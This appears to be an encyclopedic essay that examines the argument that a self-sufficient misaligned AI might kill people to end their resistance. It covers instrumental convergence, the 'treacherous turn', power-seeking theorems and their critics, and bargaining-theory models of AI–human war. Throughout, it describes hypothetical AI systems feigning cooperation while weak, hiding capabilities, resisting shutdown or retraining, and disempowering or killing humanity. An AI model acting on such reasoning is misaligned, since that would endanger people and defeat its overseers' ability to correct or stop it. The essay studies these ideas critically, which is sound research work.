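# Would an AI that no longer needs people try to kill them? The argument, the evidence and the objections

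## The question and the steps of the argument

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether people could lose control of the systems they build. A narrower argument within that debate is that an AI with its own aims would expect people to resist it and, once it could manage without human help, might kill most of them to end the resistance. The usual example of how it could do this is an engineered pandemic. No AI has tried this, and the argument concerns systems far less dependent on people than any that exist today.

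Humanity could lose control of AI without anyone being killed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI could end with one side overtaking the other, with a war, or with humanity losing control to the AI. They write that loss of control could endanger human survival, which is a much weaker claim than that it would. The argument that AI would try to kill people therefore has to show why loss of control would lead to that.

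### Terms

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A system has an aim, in this behavioural sense, if it picks actions that lead to some result and picks different ones when something gets in the way.

An *instrumental goal* is something wanted because it helps to achieve something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on what advanced AI systems would pursue, gives the example of filling in a tax return. Almost nobody wants to do this for its own sake, but someone who wants to raise a family and someone who wants to sail round the world both do it, because trouble with the tax office would spoil either plan. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different final goals give reasons for the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

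*Disempowerment* means people's lasting loss of the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not anyone dies. It would happen suddenly in an *AI takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power against people's will, but it could also happen slowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path on which institutions hand over one decision after another to AI, each for sensible reasons, until nobody can take them back. People might then still be numerous and prosperous.

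A *mass-casualty option* is a course of action that would kill a large part of humanity. This means many more deaths than the several million that Chin (2025) gives as an example of a catastrophe in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which is fewer than one in a thousand of the people now alive. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an event that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived.

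### Misuse, deliberate killing and side effects

AI could figure in mass death in three quite different ways, and public discussion often runs them together.

A person might use an AI to kill. This is *misuse*, and the AI may be working exactly as designed. Chin classes the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons this way, as an intentional human act. Making AI systems more obedient does nothing to prevent misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two dangers as a dilemma, in which a misaligned system might disempower humanity, while one that faithfully serves the people who control it would concentrate power in their hands to an unprecedented degree.

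An AI might also kill people as a means to its own ends, because their deaths would stop them from interfering.

People might instead die as a side effect of what an AI builds. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that if people use resources that a far more capable AI also wants, the AI will take those resources. People would then die because they had lost what they need to live, even if they had no ability to resist the AI.

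A fairly simple test can distinguish killing as a means from killing as a side effect, even when the result is the same. The test is whether the AI's plan would have been at risk if the people had survived by luck, with their power to act intact. If so, killing them was a means; if their survival would have made no difference to the plan, their deaths were a side effect. A company that floods a valley for a reservoir kills the voles there as a side effect, since it would not care if they had all moved uphill. But a farmer who poisons voles to save a crop kills them as a means, because any that survived could still damage it.

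The argument about an AI that no longer needs people concerns the farmer's case, and it needs its own evidence. A demonstration that a chatbot can help a malicious user, for example, is not evidence that an AI would try to kill anyone on its own initiative.

Existing classifications do not quite isolate deliberate killing by an AI. Chin notes that people often divide AI risks by intent into accidents and misuse. Deliberate killing by an AI fits neither label well, since no human intends it, but it is hardly an accident. Sienicki and Sienicki come closer by distinguishing harm that an AI causes by its own actions, harm that it enables a user to do, and harm that arises from the way people, institutions and machines interact. Their first class, AI-driven harm, still includes both the reservoir and the poison cases, so the question of killing needs a further distinction.

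Sienicki and Sienicki's paper is most helpful in answering a common objection, that machines have no feelings and so could not want to kill. They reply that the explanation requires neither hostility nor consciousness. A system that compares possible plans and picks the one with the best expected result by its own measure will pick a harmful plan whenever that plan comes out ahead and nothing rules it out. Similarly, the farmer does not need to hate voles to kill them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to override an AI as a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, so its argument also does not depend on the AI disliking them.

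This answers the objection but does little to support the argument. *The Veto Variable* concedes that knowing the direction of a pressure, but not its size, gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Sienicki and Sienicki add that a trained system may not notice an incentive that exists in theory, or may notice it and not act on it. Their paper is conceptual, so it reports no experiments, and it gives no probability of extinction.

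### Where the argument came from

The idea took shape in Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which described tendencies that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would show, including protecting itself and acquiring resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of the conference talk on the paper, illustrates these tendencies with a chess-playing robot. Once switched off, the robot would play no more games, so it rates any action that lets this happen as very bad and will act to prevent it. Omohundro's contribution was to derive dangerous behaviour from a goal as harmless as chess.

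A robot could resist being switched off without killing anyone. Omohundro went further in a 2014 article, which the commentary site Hot Air quoted in *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014). If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, the article argues, it gains a reason for "permanently stopping the roboticist". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, while some adults in lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, to object. The logic is easy partly because the robot is so simple. It has a single goal that is never finished, no other machine will play its games for it, and resisting has no downside. Sienicki and Sienicki list a completed task, a replacement system and the downsides of each choice as things that can remove the incentive.

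Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, added the idea that an AI could be indifferent to people and still destroy them. In his 2008 chapter, "AI as a positive and a negative factor in global risk", he argued that it could do so simply because it had another use for the matter in their bodies. He also imagined an AI with its own fast manufacturing, which would not need robot armies or blackmail. By the test above, the deaths he described are mostly a side effect, because the AI would be using people as raw material and hardly treating them as opponents.

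In a 2012 paper, Bostrom turned these observations into two general theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever system might care about nothing except calculating digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that such a system would have reasons to gather resources and remove threats to itself. Bostrom notes in a footnote that people might be threats and are certainly physical resources. He also states a condition that the rest of the argument depends on. The pi-calculating machine cooperates until it expects to get more digits by destroying the human species than by continuing to cooperate.

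Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, joined the two roles into one sequence. The AI takes resources that people depend on, correctly recognises that they don't want it to, and so has a threat to deal with. In this account, the AI wants resources first, and the conflict over them gives it a motive to kill people deliberately.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, added a claim about timing. An extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves cooperatively while weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. The idea explains why a dangerous system might pass every test. But if good behaviour is such weak evidence of safety, it is hard to say what observation could count against the danger.

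Philosophers have since examined the reasoning and found weaknesses. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusions people draw from it. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, set out the book's argument premise by premise. One premise grants the AI the means to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. If that premise holds, it hardly matters whether the AI could strike a deal or needs anyone's help, but both questions matter a great deal for a system with less than total power.

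### The six premises

Spelled out for such a system, the argument has six premises:

1. The AI's aims conflict with people's.
2. People could thwart it.
3. No bargain with people is better for it than conflict.
4. It can do without people.
5. It has the capability to kill a large part of humanity.
6. Nothing it values makes it spare them.

If all six premises are true, the AI has a reason to take a mass-casualty option, the means to do it, and no reason to hold back. Any of the premises could be false, and how much that weakens the conclusion depends on which one it is.

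If the AI's aims do not conflict with people's, contrary to premise 1, the argument for both killing and takeover fails, though people could still misuse the AI. Unintended aims do not always create a conflict. For example, a system content to keep calculating on the hardware it already has could have aims that nobody intended without opposing anyone. The effect is similar if, contrary to premise 3, a good enough bargain is available. The aims still conflict, but the AI gains more from a deal than from a fight, and people who have something to offer keep some say over what happens to them.

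If premise 4 or premise 6 is false, the danger is that an AI would disempower people without killing them all. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations and make its chips, contrary to premise 4, would ruin itself by killing them, but it might still rule them. Only a *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems whose machines and supply chains could maintain and multiply themselves if all people died, could kill everyone without ruining itself. An AI that placed some value on human lives, contrary to premise 6, might also seize power but let people live.

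The argument requires that people have the power to thwart the AI (premise 2). If they don't, the AI has no need to kill them to remove resistance, though they might still die as the voles in the valley do. This puts premise 2 in some tension with premise 5. An AI that could kill most people may have little to fear from them, yet both premises have to be true of the same system at the same time. One way to reconcile them is to put the threat in the future. People who cannot stop the AI today might build a rival to it next year, and it could strike early to prevent that.

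If premise 5 fails and the AI lacks the capability, it still has its motive, and it either waits or tries and fails, perhaps killing many people in the attempt. Capability here means more than intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system may excel at mathematics, science or programming but have little influence outside the setting where people use it. They also ask what the system has access to, how freely it can act, and how long it can keep going.

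Even if each of the six premises looks likely, it can be unlikely that all six are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the truth of those before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be under 2 percent. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. Each probability has to take the earlier premises into account because the premises are related. For example, an AI able to kill billions of people is probably also closer to managing without them. The calculation also covers only one system. If the world comes to contain many powerful AIs, a single one that meets all six conditions would be enough.

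Even then the conclusion is mass killing, and extinction needs a further step. Sienicki and Sienicki express the gap as a product. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and E a permanent loss of one of three things: the human species, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, or people's influence over their future. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all three losses once the catastrophe has happened. Then

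P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q).

Evidence that raises P(C) does not change Q. People live all over the world, they differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, and some would adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no one would survive despite this. An AI that kills to remove resistance would also lose that reason to kill once the remaining survivors could no longer threaten it. Their deaths would have to come from something else, such as the side effects of what the AI went on to build.

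## Why an AI might treat people as an obstacle

People are an obstacle to an AI if they can stop it from achieving its goals, and an AI that plans well enough to take this into account will treat them as one.

### From a goal to a reason to prevent interference

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI assistant with a web browser and limited access to its user's bank account. The user asks it to find a great television at a great price. The assistant works much like a chess computer, choosing moves that fit into a plan for getting that result, but its possible moves include writing to other people and running its own programs.

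An AI assistant that is trying to get a television will fail if someone switches it off halfway through. It will also fail if someone retrains it to look for refrigerators, even though it keeps running. People can use the same two methods to stop an AI from reaching most goals that take time. The AI's results therefore depend on how people respond to it, and if it can predict those responses, it will rank its plans partly by the response each would provoke.

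Suppose a system would achieve 100 units of whatever it aims for if people left it alone, and nothing if they overrode it. If it puts the chance of an override at 10 percent, it expects to achieve 90 units. Anything that removed the possibility of an override would therefore be worth up to 10 units to it.

*The Veto Variable* argues that this kind of discount applies to almost any goal that a system treats as settled. The system's response depends on how much each option would help or hinder the goal. Complying, or becoming too useful to switch off, may hinder it less than removing anybody would. If every way of reducing the risk of being switched off would do the goal more harm than good, the system bears the risk. For a system that is unsure whether it has the right goal, however, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to make a mistake. The paper accepts that such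 a system would prefer to defer, provided it judges its own uncertainty well and people are reasonably rational.

The claim that an AI would have reason to resist retraining is more contested than the claim that it would have reason to resist being switched off. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has changed its goal no longer has the old one and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. The natural reply is that the agent still has the old goal when it decides whether to allow the change, and can see that allowing it will advance that goal less than refusing would.

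A result by the philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supports the reply, although Gallow is a critic of the wider argument. An agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits it to the first prize. Gallow lets the agent care about the change itself, so there are three outcomes to compare, two of which are open to it if it keeps its desires. If we know nothing about what it wants, it is more likely than not to keep them. (With scores drawn independently from one continuous distribution, the odds are two in three.)

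### Why it would behave well while weak

Now suppose that the system in the numerical example could also try to put itself permanently beyond people's control. If it succeeds, it gets its 100 units, and if it fails, people switch it off for good. With a 60 percent chance of success it expects 60 units from trying and 90 from behaving well, so it behaves well. With a 95 percent chance it tries. In general it tries only when

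s > 1 − p,

where s is the chance that the attempt succeeds and p is the chance that people override the system even if it behaves.

Below that threshold, a misaligned system may act just like one that shares its developers' aims. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system that has cooperated suddenly strikes because its odds of success have improved, with no change in its aims.

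The inequality also shows that a misaligned system might act before it is likely to succeed. If people are 80 percent likely to override the system whatever it does, it expects only 20 units from behaving, so a 25 percent chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. That attempt would probably fail, and people would learn from it. A system that overestimated its chances would also reveal itself early. Waiting is risky too, because developers replace their models, and the replacement may have other aims. So the treacherous turn requires a system that judges its own odds well, expects people to leave it alone for the time being, and loses little by waiting.

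Not every misaligned system would meet those conditions, which makes the idea somewhat easier to test than it first appears. Karnofsky compares the danger to a coup, which is hard to see coming because the plotters hide it, but he does expect some warning signs. These could be ambiguous, however, and could arrive while companies were rushing to deploy the systems. Training could make the problem worse if developers penalise the deception they notice and unknowingly reward the deception they miss, because this may select for systems that are better at avoiding detection.

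### Resources and rivals

Advocates of the argument also point out that people are made of material an AI could use. Living things store energy, and an AI indifferent to them might use the biosphere as fuel, or take so much of the sun's output that the Earth froze. A system with an open-ended goal would collect energy from any source that yielded more than it took to exploit, even though the rest of the universe holds far more energy. But these deaths would be a side effect, like those of the voles in the flooded valley. They also presuppose engineering on the scale of a solar system, so they have little bearing on an AI whose main aim is to stop people interfering.

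Another reason, which comes closer to a motive for deliberate killing, is that people might build a rival. People who have just built one superintelligence can presumably build another, and the new one might have similar abilities but different aims. Advocates add that removing people is probably easier than protecting everything the AI builds against an unknown rival.

The argument depends mostly on that comparison, but its proponents usually assert the result without working it out. Very few people can build advanced AI, and they need specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and years of accumulated research. An AI that controlled those things could prevent anyone from building a rival and leave more or less everyone alive, just as inspectors can keep a country from making nuclear weapons without harming its inhabitants. Mass killing would be the better plan only if such control was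 unreliable or took a great deal of resources.

### Many ordinary minds

Much of this discussion imagines one system far cleverer than any human, but Karnofsky argues that systems of roughly human ability could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. On the estimates Karnofsky used, whoever trained the first system able to do the work of a person at a computer could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy hardware for more copies.

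The exact figures depend on when such systems arrive. Karnofsky assumed a fairly early date, around 2036, and a later one would make the numbers larger. Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the systems coordinate against people, which Karnofsky supposes while setting aside the question of motive. This is easier to believe of copies of one model than of the same number of strangers, but harder to believe of systems that competing companies have trained for different purposes. The second concerns the machines the copies run on, which people could unplug. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the copies, but doubts that it would stop them.

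"Defeat" here includes containing or enslaving people as well as killing them, so the argument is about who would win and leaves open what the winner would do. It does help explain how people could be a real threat to an AI that is also able to kill most of them. People would be serious opponents for a very large number of systems no cleverer than they are, even if those systems could win.

Leonard Dung, who co-wrote *Misalignment or misuse?*, has combined considerations like these into an argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that it will become possible to build AI that can do this, and that somebody will then build it because of competition and failures of coordination. Some of these systems will be misaligned, in his view, because aligning them is hard and many groups will be building them. He argues that the misaligned systems will try to disempower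 humanity because doing so is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals.

The final step is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which goes rather quickly from the claim that something is useful to the claim that an AI will try to get it. In his own definition, Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise the chances of achieving many different goals in many situations. Most of the technical work since then concerns whether that inference is sound.

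### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether the tendency to avoid shutdown follows from the structure of a decision, or whether people expect it only because they imagine machines as people. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

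A small example contains most of the idea. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in any one of three states, A, B or C. If it goes left, it switches off and stays off. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so nothing matters except where it ends up. Now draw a reward for each of the four end states, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to receive the highest reward, and three of the four lie to the right, so

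P(going right is best) = 3/4.

If there are n end states on the right, the probability that going right is best is n/(n + 1). With 999 of them, switching off would be best in only one draw in a thousand.

The theorem does not depend on random draws. Four fixed rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be distributed over the four end states in 24 ways. The "off" state gets the 10 in six of these, and in the other 18 the agent does better by going right. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result, which is roughly that if the long-run outcomes on one side of a fork include a relabelled copy of those on the other side, then for any reward function at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger side as favour the smaller.

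Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthened this result for a similar toy environment. For every reward function in that environment, at least three-quarters of its rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. They suggest that in Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of long-run outcomes, perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

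Power has a precise meaning in this work. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the best total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s to begin with, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much future rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The fork with only its three right-hand options would have a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. So power is the ability to do well by many different standards, and an agent that stays on has more of it than one that switches off.

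The theorem is weak evidence about trained systems. It concerns optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings. It also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately, if imperfectly. Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to goals that an agent might learn in training. *The Veto Variable* points out that this result is also theoretical, not experimental, and that it assumes the agent learns some goal consistent with its training.

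The theorem does not cover killing. The example has no people at the fork and does not specify what going right involves. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Adding people to the model would not obviously settle whether optimal agents would tend to kill them, because killing them would make every end state with people in it unreachable.

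### What the critics conclude

Thorstad challenges the counting by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. Someone who trusts the counting must then accept that designers could remove the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland. The alternative is to say that a sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike and value them alike. In that case, the number of states on each side of a fork is a poor guide to what the agent will do, including in the original example.

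Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by rearranging its values. If someone puts a value of 1 on helping an old lady across the street and −100 on robbing her, swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber. That doesn't mean this person was lucky not to turn out a robber, because upbringing made one set of values much more likely than the other. Training might do the same for an AI.

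Both objections are good reasons not to use the theorem to predict what an AI will do. They are weaker against the simpler argument about shutdown, which doesn't assume that goals are random. *The Veto Variable* replies to such critics that if a goal requires the system to keep running for some time, shutting it down early means it achieves less of that goal, regardless of what other goals are possible.

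Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence fall short, but the danger could still be real. Thorstad also argues, more hopefully, that language models understand morality well. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is decent evidence that such systems will not misread their instructions in the crude ways described in older thought experiments. It is weaker evidence about what they will do, since a system can know the right answer without giving it much weight when it acts.

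Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent could have any desires at all, and asks which choices it would then be likely to make. In a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options, or a series of choices, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, and concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

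An agent can favour having further choices without favouring its own survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

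*Misalignment or misuse?* replies that Gallow mostly analyses one-off decisions, while the dangerous cases involve long sequences of decisions. It adds that Gallow's findings about sequences do not contradict instrumental convergence. The reply is partly fair, but the roulette example is itself a sequence.

A better reply objects to how Gallow models our ignorance of an agent's goals. Gallow assumes that how much the agent likes one possible world is no evidence of how much it likes any other. But an agent that highly values a million paperclips will surely not be indifferent to a million and one, and resources may be useful for goals with that sort of structure much more often than for random ones. Gallow has accepted that this is the place to object, and has asked what probability distribution the objectors would use instead. That is hard to answer without knowing how training shapes goals,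 which is close to Gallow's own point. The paper ends by calling for empirical work on what, if anything, AI systems will want.

Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Surviving usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because it can still do nothing, which would have roughly the same results as its destruction, and it has other options too. When one set of options includes everything in another set and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

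Real choices are rarely that neat. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second kind lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that wants only to avoid one particular outcome prefers the first kind, which makes success certain, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes prefers the second kind, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Neither kind of power is greater in a sense that would let us predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose.

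Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but may not predict much, except about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Almost any agent would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to try for it. People who worry about superintelligence can reply that this exception is the case they have in mind, which is a good reply if one system gets far ahead of everyone else. But in a world with many powerful AI systems, companies and governments, nobody may ever be in a position to gain that much power, and Tarsney thinks the thesis would then be relatively uninformative.

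### From some power to all of it

Even an AI that seeks power may not seek very much. Thorstad notes that most people want to be paid every month, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly any try to rule the world, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. The argument for an AI takeover depends on AI systems that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Evidence that they would like somewhat more power than they have does not show that they would go that far.

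In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes the related argument that the standard accounts of what it is to promote a goal do not support the dangerous kind of convergence. *Misalignment or misuse?* summarises this as the claim that taking extreme amounts of power does not generally serve a goal better than taking moderate amounts, and replies that this depends on the goal. "Have fun tonight" is soon satisfied, but "maximise pleasure" has no limit in time or space, and developers have commercial reasons to build systems with open-ended goals. The reply also draws on Dung's earlier claim that a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy to disempower humanity, so even a modest benefit would justify the effort.

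It is also unclear whether trained systems maximise anything. They may instead have competing habits that different situations trigger, as people partly do. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that any system worth calling generally intelligent would be able to plan, and that even a planner that is not perfectly consistent can recognise that power is useful. This seems right, but it is better support for the claim that such a system would notice the incentive to seek power than for the claim that it would act on that incentive fully.

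More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and refuse to give way, they compete for power at least partly, but the competition may be limited to what they disagree about. For example, an AI that wants to keep calculating needs people not to switch off its computers, but it can be indifferent to how they run their schools.

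In the earlier example, cutting the chance of an override from 10 percent to 1 percent gains the AI 9 of the 100 units, and dealing with the few people and institutions most able to intervene might be enough to achieve that. Getting from 1 percent to zero gains only one more unit, and would require making sure that nobody anywhere could ever intervene again. An AI would fight humanity for that last unit only if it expected to lose less than one unit by fighting, counting the risk of defeat, and if people could offer nothing that would make it feel safe enough without a fight.

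## Whether a bargain would serve an AI better than conflict

Most disputes between countries end without a war, even when the countries want incompatible things. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some agreement that both sides would prefer to war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway, and the answer became known as the bargaining theory of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein applies the theory to AI systems of roughly human ability and concludes that there is a significant chance of war. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that people could make conflict less likely by letting AI systems own property and make contracts.

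Salib and Goldstein use "conflict" to cover much more than killing. They count shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely as an attack by people. They count anything an AI does that would stop people from pursuing their own goals as an attack by the AI. An AI with a reason to fight therefore has a reason to disempower people, but not necessarily a reason to kill them.

### The bargaining model

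Suppose people and an AI both want a prize worth V, such as control of the world's computers and energy. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p, and otherwise people do. Fighting costs the AI c and costs people d, whoever wins. Conflict is therefore worth

pV − c to the AI, and (1 − p)V − d to people.

With V = 100, p = 0.6 and c = d = 10, the AI expects 50 from fighting and people expect 30. The other 20 are lost in the fight. Any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than fighting. The range of such deals is always c + d wide, so the more destructive a fight would be, the easier it should be to find a deal that both sides prefer.

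This is a serious problem for the claim that no bargain would be better for the AI than conflict. In the model, some bargain is better for the AI whenever fighting uses up or destroys anything of value, however different the two sides' goals are. Someone who expects conflict has to explain why the two sides would fail to reach a deal or keep it.

### Disagreement about who would win

The AI and people might fail to agree because they estimate p, the AI's chance of winning, differently. Suppose the AI puts it at 80 percent and people put it at 50 percent. The AI then wants at least 70, but people will give up no more than 60. In general, there is no deal if the AI's estimate is higher than people's by more than (c + d)/V, which is 20 percentage points in this example.

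Goldstein thinks people and AI are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's odds of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. People who are used to thinking of AI as a tool may assume they cannot lose, and both sides have a reason to bluff.

An AI that people can still switch off has a further difficulty. To get a good deal, it has to show them how strong it is, but that may persuade them to shut it down. If it hides its abilities instead, as in the treacherous turn, people will underestimate it and offer too little.

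### The commitment problem

Now suppose that both sides know the odds exactly, but the AI is improving. It would win with probability 0.6 today and 0.95 before long. Fighting will then be worth 85 to the AI, so it could insist on at least that much, leaving people with at most 15. They might get nothing, since by then fighting would be worth less than nothing to them. Fighting today is worth 30 to people, so they have a reason to act before the AI gets stronger. The AI has a reason to expect this and perhaps to strike first.

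People and the AI would both do better if the AI could make a binding promise never to take more than 60. People would then get 40 instead of the 30 they would get by fighting, and the AI would get 60 instead of 50. But once the AI is stronger, it can get at least 85 by breaking the promise, and nobody will be able to enforce it. This is a *commitment problem*, a situation in which two sides would gain from a deal but one cannot be trusted to keep it later.

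Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI could try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. The commitment problem explains how an AI could come to see people this way even if nobody wanted a fight. Because people cannot rely on the AI's promises, they have a good reason to stop it while they still can. An AI that noticed this would expect resistance, even if it didn't believe that people were hostile or foolish.

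If p′ is the AI's later chance of winning, the most that people can hope for later is (1 − p′)V + c, and fighting now is worth (1 − p)V − d to them. Acting early is therefore better for them whenever

(p′ − p)V > c + d.

In the example, the left side is 35 and the right side is 20. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.75, the left side would be 15, and it would make sense for people to wait, provided they expected reasonably good terms.

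Historians have described several wars and raids as attempts to keep a rival from growing stronger. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and some scholars' view that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining on it. He expects the shift in power to be larger with AI because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves.

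The speed of the shift matters because an AI could compensate people in advance by letting them keep nearly everything until it grew stronger. Suppose that 30 of the 100 units arrive before the shift and 70 after it. People could keep all 30 and then up to 13.5 of the rest, for a total of 43.5, which is more than the 30 they expect from fighting. But if only 10 units arrive before the shift, people could get at most 24.5, and no advance compensation would be enough. Goldstein notes that Fearon similarly concluded in later work that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually.

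People would also have trouble making promises the AI could rely on. Suppose they offer it a generous share if it accepts a reliable off-switch, which reduces its chance of winning a later fight from 0.6 to, say, 0.3. Once the switch is in place, people have no reason to let the AI keep more than 40. Fighting today is worth 50 to it, so it refuses the offer. An off-switch is the concession that would reassure people most, but this problem makes it one of the hardest for an AI to accept. Goldstein compares the problem to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where whichever side held the high ground would have gained a decisive advantage.

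### Dependence on people

An AI that still depended on people would lose a great deal by fighting them, even if it won. Suppose this dependence raises c, the AI's loss from fighting, from 10 to 60. If p, its chance of winning, is 0.6, fighting is worth nothing to it. Even when p reaches 0.95, fighting is worth only 35, so people could keep as much as 65. The two sides' losses from fighting total 70, twice the 35 units people stand to lose as p rises, so people no longer have a clear reason to attack early.

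Dependence makes peace possible, but it does not guarantee good terms. In this example people might get 65 or almost nothing, depending on how well they bargain. Dependence may also end. If c fell back to 10 while p stayed at 0.95, the most people could keep would drop from 65 to 15, even though the AI had become no better at fighting. People who saw this coming would have the same reason to act early as if the AI were arming itself, which is why the time at which an AI could do without them matters so much.

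### What the model leaves out

The model treats "people" as a single player, but the people who decide whether to shut down an AI may bear very little of the risk. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI company benefits from replacing a misaligned system, while any retaliation could fall on everyone. For the company, d may be close to zero, even if it is enormous for humanity. Conflict is then more likely than the model implies. An AI could also offer one company or country a good deal at the expense of the others, and that bargain would not protect most people.

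The model also treats the AI as a single player that values every unit of the prize equally. If an AI needs only 20 of the 100 units to achieve everything it wants, it will prefer a guaranteed 20 to a 60 percent chance of 100. An AI whose goal requires 80 units will reject every deal that people would offer. How much of the prize an AI needs can therefore matter more than its odds of winning, and the model leaves this out. Several AI systems with different goals would complicate bargaining further, since each would have to consider the others as well as people.

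Finally, the model allows only for peace or a fight to the finish, but most real wars end well before either side is destroyed. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if the other does too, so each needs some signal of what the other will do.

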